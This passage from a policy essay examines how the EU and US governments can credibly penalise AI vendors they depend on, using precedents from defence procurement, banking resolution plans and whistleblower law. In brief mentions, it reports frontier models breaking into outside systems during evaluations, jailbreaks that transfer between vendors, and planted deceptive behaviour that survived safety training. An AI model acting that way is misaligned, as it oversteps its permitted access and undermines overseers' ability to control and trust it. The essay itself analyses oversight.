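If the Commission overcomes the exemption, it must still show that the company was at least negligent. Huxiu, citing safety experts, reports that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If internal records confirm this, the Commission could argue that OpenAI ignored a warning.

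A company could also object to a fine for something it did before the Commission had the power to fine it. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and both companies had disclosed their break-ins by then. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same poor precautions continued after 2 August.

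Virkkunen insisted in October that the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). As an official about to enforce those rules, she has a strong incentive to say so, and no court has ruled on whether they are adequate.

The Commission might find it easier to fine a company for hiding the facts about a break-in than for the break-in itself. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says that refusing an information request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

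### Europe's need for the same models

The incidents alarmed the Commission because they showed how well these models can hack. The same ability makes the models valuable for finding weaknesses in Europe's systems before attackers do.

On 7 July the Commission published a plan for using AI in cybersecurity. In the text held by the Council of the EU, the Commission concedes that frontier capabilities are "mainly developed outside" the EU. It proposes a secure platform for testing AI and a blueprint to help public and private organisations get access to advanced models. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations that depend on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

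Virkkunen gave the plan two aims in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*: models with strong hacking abilities must be safe, and "Europeans must have access to use them". She is responsible for both enforcing the rules on vendors and persuading them to share their models. In the terms used earlier, this is mainly security dependence. Her position resembles that of a US agency that both regulates a vendor and buys from it, although ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was trying to obtain the model rather than keep a service it already relied on.

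The EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA gained access to the newer Mythos 5 only in September. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

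Anthropic did not cause all of this delay, because American export controls kept Mythos 5 offline until the start of July. ENISA then went about ten more weeks without access. Some of that time may have gone to security arrangements, which would be reasonable for a model whose developer considered it dangerous.

The Commission's new powers would not necessarily have made this quicker. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model to check whether its provider is complying or to investigate a systemic risk, but it does not entitle ENISA to use the model to protect hospitals or power grids. Europe needs the vendor's agreement for that, and the vendor can refuse without breaking the Act.

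Neither company is known to have threatened to withhold a model because of the inquiries. A vendor might not need to make such a threat, since officials know they will want its next model too. A delay also wouldn't look unusual. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late because companies are finishing their compliance work.

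### The threat of American retaliation

The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. In July it fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains dominant technology platforms, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as he said it had when the Commission enforced its digital rules in December 2025.

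Penalizing a vendor normally costs the enforcer little, but a tariff imposed in response would make it expensive. Suppose officials see a one-in-ten chance that fining an American vendor would lead to tariffs costing European exporters €5 billion. The expected cost is €500 million, so the fine would be worthwhile only if the future compliance it brought were worth more than that. Reducing the fine might not help much, since Washington could object to the decision whatever the amount. The cost would fall on carmakers and other exporters that had nothing to do with AI.

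The American government can also cut off the product, as it did in June. That order was unrelated to European enforcement, but European officials now know that their access depends on Washington as well as on Anthropic.

However, the Google case also suggests that the threat does not always work. The Commission fined Google after American objections to its earlier decisions. It then sent its first information requests under the AI Act within weeks of the tariff threat, although these would probably provoke Washington less than a fine.

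### Has dependence slowed the Commission?

The sequence of events would suit someone who believes that it has.

| Date in 2026 | Enforcement | Access and relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic agrees to share Mythos; US export controls take Mythos 5 offline |
| July | Both companies report their break-ins | Cybersecurity plan; Google fine and tariff threat |
| August | Powers take effect on the 2nd; first requests on the 24th | |
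| September | | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |
| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic become public | |
| December | Formal proceedings reported as possible within weeks | |

The Commission was negotiating for access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, and reports of a formal request to the company emerged about a month after ENISA received the model. The Commission first relied on documents provided voluntarily, and it left some developers out of its August requests because it was already talking to them. All of this is consistent with a regulator that feared losing access.

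But OpenAI had given ENISA its models earlier, so the Commission had less reason to wait before pressing OpenAI. The October reports name both companies together, which is weak evidence that the negotiations with Anthropic did not set the timetable, though the Commission may have preferred to handle two similar cases at once. It will also want future models from both companies.

The Commission's pace is not unusual either. It gained the power to use these tools on 2 August, and the regulation on how it conducts proceedings came into force about a week later. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of August 2023, when that law's main duties took effect, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January,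 it will have moved at about the same speed, with a newer law and less experience.

It also has few staff for this work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The staff also face other demands. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover threats to fundamental rights as well as hacking and loss of control.

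The disputed research exemption gives the Commission another good reason to be careful. If it opened its first case under the model rules and lost in court because the Act did not cover the conduct, every vendor would learn that the Commission has no authority over testing. Even if it did not need Mythos, the Commission would want to read the companies' replies closely before taking that risk.

Dependence could still be affecting officials' decisions without leaving any sign. In the American case, Anthropic's lawsuit brought out emails and memos that helped Judge Lin decide why the Pentagon had acted. European proceedings may reveal less, because a company's right to see the Commission's file does not cover internal documents. If an official advised waiting until ENISA had its access, neither company would normally find out.

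The Commission's treatment of a vendor whose models it is not trying to obtain would be a better guide to whether dependence affects enforcement. Huxiu reports that Meta's Muse Spark also broke into outside systems during an evaluation. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more information requests. If the Commission pursued Meta much faster than OpenAI and Anthropic over a similar incident, dependence would be one possible explanation, but so would Meta's refusal to sign. A developer that had signed the code, and whose models ENISA did not want, would be a more informative comparison.

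## Ways to make penalties against a needed vendor credible

Governments will continue to need capable AI models, but they can prepare in advance to make penalties against a vendor more credible. They can keep a replacement ready, so that they lose less by dropping the vendor. They can take the decision away from the officials who rely on the product. They can choose penalties that cost the vendor money but leave its model running.

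### A second supplier

The US Air Force once paid to end its dependence on a single jet engine. In the 1970s, only Pratt & Whitney supplied engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engines wore out quickly and sometimes stalled in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engined F-16. The Air Force and the company could not agree on who should pay to fix them.

*The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, Camm's study for the research organisation RAND, recounts how the Air Force responded. In 1979 it began funding a rival engine from General Electric, although Pratt & Whitney fought the plan. In 1984, after a competition, the Air Force decided to buy from both companies, and both delivered improved engines on schedule and without cost overruns.

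With two suppliers, the Air Force could punish one company's poor work by giving the other more of the next orders, without grounding any aircraft. Camm considers that threat credible and thinks it made both companies more responsive. It also helped that both engines relied on existing technology and that the Air Force's managers had long experience with engines.

The evidence on whether dual sourcing saves money is mixed. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that using two suppliers significantly reduced what the US government paid for tactical missiles. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech paper, found that dual sourcing lost money in all four missile programmes it examined. When Congress considered a second engine for the newer F-35 fighter, three official reviews variously estimated that competition would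 have to save 12%, 25% or 40% to cover its cost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009).

Saving money may be the wrong test, though. The magazine notes that the Air Force's main goal in the 1980s was a more reliable engine. Lyon also found that the government turned to a second missile supplier more often after the first had quality problems. The Pentagon cancelled the second F-35 engine in 2011. Three years later one aircraft's engine caught fire during take-off, and the whole fleet was temporarily grounded because every F-35 used the same engine.

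A second AI model should cost much less than a second engine, because its developer has already built it for other customers. The agency mainly pays for security approval, testing and connecting the model to its systems, but it has to do that work in advance. The Pentagon had agreements with four AI developers in July 2025, as Albon reported, yet it was relying on Claude alone for classified work when it quarrelled with Anthropic seven months later.

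The replacement may also be worse. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the models themselves may explain little of the difference. An agency that wants a usable substitute has to give it the same tools as the model it would replace.

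Two vendors' models may share a flaw. Mehta points out that a "jailbreak", a technique for defeating a model's safeguards, may work on similar systems from several developers. An agency that dropped one vendor over such a flaw could pay for the switch and be no safer. Before switching, it should therefore test the substitute with the inputs that exposed the flaw. If both models fail, fining both vendors makes more sense than replacing one with the other.

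### Work that another model can take over

Agencies can also make switching cheaper by keeping their work in a form that other models can use. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) directs them to consider data portability and long-term compatibility between systems to avoid costly dependence. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, agencies should arrange the transfer of data and knowledge as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. For cloud services, Eyre proposes buying from several providers at once and banning egress fees, the charges for moving data out.

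Removing exit fees may not be enough to make customers switch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to transfer their data out in early 2024, but Britain's competition authority reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider each year. Staff skills and software built for one cloud are harder to move than data.

Prompts have the same problem, since one that staff spent months refining for Claude may work badly on Gemini. A good set of tests is easier to reuse. If a benefits office keeps 500 past cases with the correct decisions, it can run them through any new model, see where the model goes wrong and rewrite its prompts.

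### What banks' resolution plans achieved

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors expected governments to rescue any bank whose collapse would damage the economy, so few believed a government's threat to let such a bank fail. After the crisis, the United States required each large bank to write a "living will", a plan for winding the bank down quickly without wider disruption. Regulators can reject a plan and penalise the bank until the plan improves.

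If living wills made rescues less likely, investors should have charged these banks more to borrow. *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018), published on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the banks' cost of capital did rise, by about 0.22 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of their average funding costs. A bank with $1 billion of funding would pay an extra $2.2 million a year. The increase was greater for banks that had posed more danger to the financial system.

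This is good evidence that planning can change what people expect a government to do. It is not conclusive, because only the largest banks had to write plans and the researchers had to construct a comparison from other firms. Investors' expectations could also be wrong.

The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 tested whether a government would use its plan for a failing bank. The Swiss regulator had spent months preparing to make investors bear the losses and to reopen the bank with new capital. Working with foreign regulators, it cut the time needed to carry out the plan to five days. Everything was ready on Sunday 19 March, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

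The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS instead. They thought a merger was more likely to restore confidence, and they supported it with emergency legislation and a guarantee of up to 9 billion Swiss francs against losses. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded that the original plan would have been workable. So planning a severe option did not ensure that the government would use it. The merger also left Switzerland with one global bank instead of two, which will make UBS harder to let fail.

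An agency's exit plan for an AI model could list every task the model performs, what would replace it, who must approve the change and which tasks staff could do by hand. Banks write their own living wills, but a vendor has little reason to write a good plan for its own replacement, so the agency would have to write most of it. The agency could then rehearse the plan by running one office on the substitute for a day.

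A rehearsal would show the agency how much service it would lose. A successful rehearsal might also convince the vendor that the agency could manage without it, but a failed one could show the vendor how badly the agency needs it. The agency should therefore rehearse small parts of the plan first and fix any problems before it makes a threat that relies on the plan.

### Open-weight models and public capacity

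An agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no vendor can switch it off. Governments can also build models themselves. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model whose weights, code and training data are open. No company can withdraw it, but it was well behind the best commercial models when it appeared.

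That could be good enough for sorting letters or summarising reports during a dispute, but it would be a poor substitute for a frontier model that finds weaknesses in government networks. Eyre recommends that before buying a system, agencies ask whether they could build it themselves or do without AI. Agencies that do this may avoid some dependence.

Open-weight models bring security risks of their own. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A model may also have hidden behaviour. Mehta cites experiments in which deceptive behaviour planted by researchers survived standard safety training. An agency can reduce these risks by choosing a developer it trusts, keeping the model off the internet and giving it only the access it needs. It also has to update the model regularly, because a substitute not updated for two years may be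 neither safe nor useful.

### Automatic penalties

If a penalty follows automatically from a proven violation, officials cannot decide at the last moment that it would be too disruptive. The US acid rain programme, which began in 1995, works this way. Power plants need an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. A plant without enough allowances owes a fine for each extra ton, originally $2,000 and since adjusted for inflation, and must also make up the shortfall. Allowances cost less than $200 in the early years, so plants had little reason to cheat, and all of them complied in the first year.

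The programme had two advantages that AI regulators mostly lack. Meters in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously, and a plant that polluted too much could buy its way back into compliance cheaply. No similar instrument measures whether a model is biased or whether its developer made "reasonable efforts". Automatic penalties suit duties that are easier to check, such as filing a report within 72 hours or keeping a promised copy of an old model.

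Penalties can punish honest mistakes, but a charge that grows with time would reduce this problem. Suppose a vendor owes $500,000 for each day an incident report is late. A clerical error that staff correct the next day would cost $500,000, while hiding the incident for 200 days would cost $100 million. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a vendor planning to hide the incident that long would expect to pay $50 million. The enforcer could refund the charge if the vendor proved that it could not have known about the incident.

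Fixed thresholds also encourage companies to stay just within them. Mehta proposes adjusting AI developers' safety requirements gradually as their measured risks change, and tightening them at once if a model crosses a declared danger level. The idea is modelled on banking rules, and no government has tried it on AI developers.

Even an automatic penalty applies only after a violation is recorded, and an official who wants to protect the vendor can avoid recording it. Someone who does not depend on the vendor's model therefore needs to be able to record violations.

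### Enforcers who do not use the product

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for checks by people outside the buying office. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own security. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) recounts that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found many required protections missing, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon then proposed inspecting contractors before giving them work. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, a revised plan cut the number of companies needing audits from about 221,000 to 78,000.

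Cost was a reasonable concern, since an outside assessment cost a company about $37,000 a year and a self-assessment about $14,300. These costs would be trivial for a handful of frontier AI developers. Tillipman suggests that the Commerce Department's testing office publish common standards and that accredited outside assessors do much of the testing. This would separate judging whether a model failed from deciding whether to keep buying it.

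An enforcer outside the buying agency may still worry about the harm that exclusion would cause. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over illegal marketing. A company convicted of serious health-care fraud normally loses the right to sell to Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and excluding Pfizer would have cut off many patients from its drugs. Prosecutors instead accepted a guilty plea from a subsidiary that, CNN later reported, had never sold a pill.

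So the government imposed a large fine but avoided the exclusion. This suggests that a separate enforcer should control fines, which don't interrupt anyone's work, and the buyer should decide whether and when to end the service. Otherwise, an enforcer that doesn't use the model could switch off a benefits system without having to deal with the people waiting for their payments.

### Suits by whistleblowers

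A company that loses a suit under the False Claims Act can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower who sued on the government's behalf typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who knew that an AI vendor had faked its bias tests could sue even if no contracting officer wanted the case. Such suits make fraud more likely to be detected and penalized.

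Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments that year in these and earlier whistleblower suits exceeded $5.3 billion. The TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* attributes $2.29 billion to suits the government had declined to take over, which suggests whistleblowers can win without an enforcer's help.

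However, the coalition, which supports whistleblowers, acknowledges in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that some large judgments were still on appeal. One was a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. The government had declined to join that suit, so the verdict probably accounts for most of the $2.29 billion. Health care also produced over $5.7 billion of the year's $6.8 billion total, so the figures are weak evidence of how such suits work against technology companies.

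An agency that keeps paying a vendor it cannot replace may still ruin a whistleblower's case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a violation counts only if it is "material" to the government's decision to pay. If the government knew about the violation and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that it was not material. The Energy Department's clause calls compliance with its AI principles "material", which helps, but the Court said that such labels do not settle the question. The agency would do better to object in writing and withhold part of the payment.

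The government can also ask a judge to dismiss a whistleblower's suit, so a White House that favoured the vendor could end the case, though it would have to do so in court. The damages depend on what the government lost. For a model that cost an agency 42 cents, three times the price is $1.26, so the whistleblower would need to prove a larger loss or rely on the separate penalties for each false claim.

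### Penalties that leave the service running

Withholding part of the price is the simplest way to punish a supplier while continuing to use its product. In 2019 the Air Force began accepting Boeing's KC-46 tanker despite faults in the cameras that guide its refuelling boom, but held back up to $28 million per aircraft. In April 2020 Boeing agreed to replace the camera system at its own expense.

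That same month, the Air Force released $882 million of the withheld money to help Boeing through the pandemic, although the new cameras were years away. The penalty had let the Air Force keep receiving tankers, but the Air Force weakened it out of concern for Boeing's finances before Boeing had fixed the fault. A contract could prevent this by requiring an independent tester to confirm the repair before the agency releases the money.

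A government can also stop a supplier from growing. Liberty Street Economics recounts that in December 2016 US regulators rejected part of Wells Fargo's living will and barred the bank from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions four months later, after the bank revised its plan. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve capped the bank at its existing size. Customers kept their accounts while the cap was in force, and it lasted until June 2025 because the bank took so long to satisfy the regulator.

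A similar rule for an AI vendor would let agencies keep using its model but forbid new orders and new users. It would hurt an expanding vendor most, and would keep the government's dependence from growing. It would do little to a vendor whose model every office already uses. The government could instead take away particular tasks that another model can do, much as prosecutors restricted KPMG's tax work but let it keep auditing companies.

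There is better evidence for outside monitors than for most partial penalties. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, studied 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which US companies accepted conditions to avoid prosecution. About a third had to hire a government-approved monitor to work inside the company. Those companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the others while the monitor was there, but the improvement disappeared after the monitor left.

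The companies with monitors may have differed in other ways, although the result held when Gallo and colleagues compared similar companies and agreements. Monitors also cost about 2% of a company's net income, and companies that had them produced fewer patented inventions even after the monitors left. A government that wants its AI vendors to lead the world might object to that. But it could limit the monitor's work to safety testing and incident reports, and keep the monitor in place for as long as agencies depend on the model. Gallo and colleagues found more lasting changes in companies' attitudes to compliance where monitors stayed longer.

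Penalties can fall on executives instead of the company. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the drug's misleading marketing. The government barred them from federal health programmes for years, while doctors could still prescribe the drug. Yet in 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to crimes that had continued until 2017, so punishing the executives did not reform the company.

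Personal liability may also discourage capable people from taking the job, or lead executives to avoid learning about violations. A narrower rule would require a named executive to sign each safety report after making reasonable checks, and would punish that person for knowingly signing a false one. An honest executive would not be punished for a flawed model. The government could carry out the threat easily, since a vendor can replace an executive much faster than an agency can replace a model.

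### Three options in the earlier example

The invented vendor from earlier would save $50 million by skipping required tests. The first row of the table repeats the original threat to exclude it, and the other rows show three ways to improve on that threat:

| Penalty | Size | Detection | Execution | Expected cost | Does it deter a $50m gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion with no replacement ready | $400m | 0.5 | 0.2 | $40m | No |
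| Exclusion with a rehearsed replacement | $400m | 0.5 | 0.3 | $60m | Yes |
| Automatic fine | $110m | 0.5 | 0.95 | $52m | Yes |
| Bar on new awards | $200m | 0.5 | 0.6 | $60m | Yes |

The rehearsed replacement makes exclusion more likely because the government would lose less service. The automatic fine is much smaller, but the vendor escapes it only if a court intervenes. The bar on new awards costs the vendor half as much as exclusion. It also forces offices waiting for the model to use something else. If that costs the government only $20 million, enforcing the bar is worthwhile to secure future compliance worth $100 million.

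None of the three options would deter the vendor if the chance of detection fell from 50% to 40%, because their expected costs would be $48 million, $42 million and $48 million, all below the vendor's gain. Imposing the automatic fine and the bar on new awards together would deter the vendor as long as the chance of detection stayed above about 22%. A government that can see little of the evidence therefore has good reason to combine moderate penalties that it is willing to use.

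### Notice, proportionality and court review

Vendors need protection from governments that punish them by mistake or for political reasons. A vendor should be told which rule it is accused of breaking, have a chance to respond, and be able to challenge a penalty in court. These safeguards slow enforcement, which can weaken the threat of a penalty if agencies come to depend more on the vendor's model in the meantime.

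But a penalty that courts would probably overturn is not very credible either. Suppose officials would impose a sweeping ban 90% of the time, but courts would uphold it only 30% of the time. The chance that it is both imposed and upheld is 27%. If officials would impose a narrower penalty after a hearing only 70% of the time, but courts would uphold it 90% of the time, the chance is 63%. A sweeping ban has more force than these figures show because it can do damage before a court stops it, but a vendor with enough money may be able to hold out until then.

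The Anthropic rulings support proportionate penalties, since the broadest measures failed in court and a narrower one survived. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) attributes the government's loss before Judge Lin to its use of powers outside the disputed contract.

Clear standards matter for deterrence as well as fairness, because a vendor cannot adjust its behaviour to a rule it doesn't know. The executive order on frontier models, for example, uses a classified benchmark and gives developers no right to challenge decisions based on it. Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass them. But she argues that the standard itself should be public and that vendors should have a meaningful way to contest decisions that affect their government business.

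Notice also gives agencies time to prepare. If an agency bars new orders on the day it sends the notice, it won't become more dependent while the vendor responds, and it can use that time to bring the substitute into service. Where waiting would be dangerous, the agency can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. For example, it could switch off one function of a model that is leaking personal data and give the vendor a hearing within days, much as agencies already suspend contractors during an investigation.

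Deadlines should apply to both sides. A vendor that has 30 days to repair its model should not get another 30 for each revised plan, and an agency that suspends a function should have to justify the suspension or end it by a fixed date. With those deadlines, safeguards would probably make fines and partial penalties more credible. They are more likely to weaken a threat of complete exclusion, because a long appeal gives the vendor time to win over officials who would rather keep its product.
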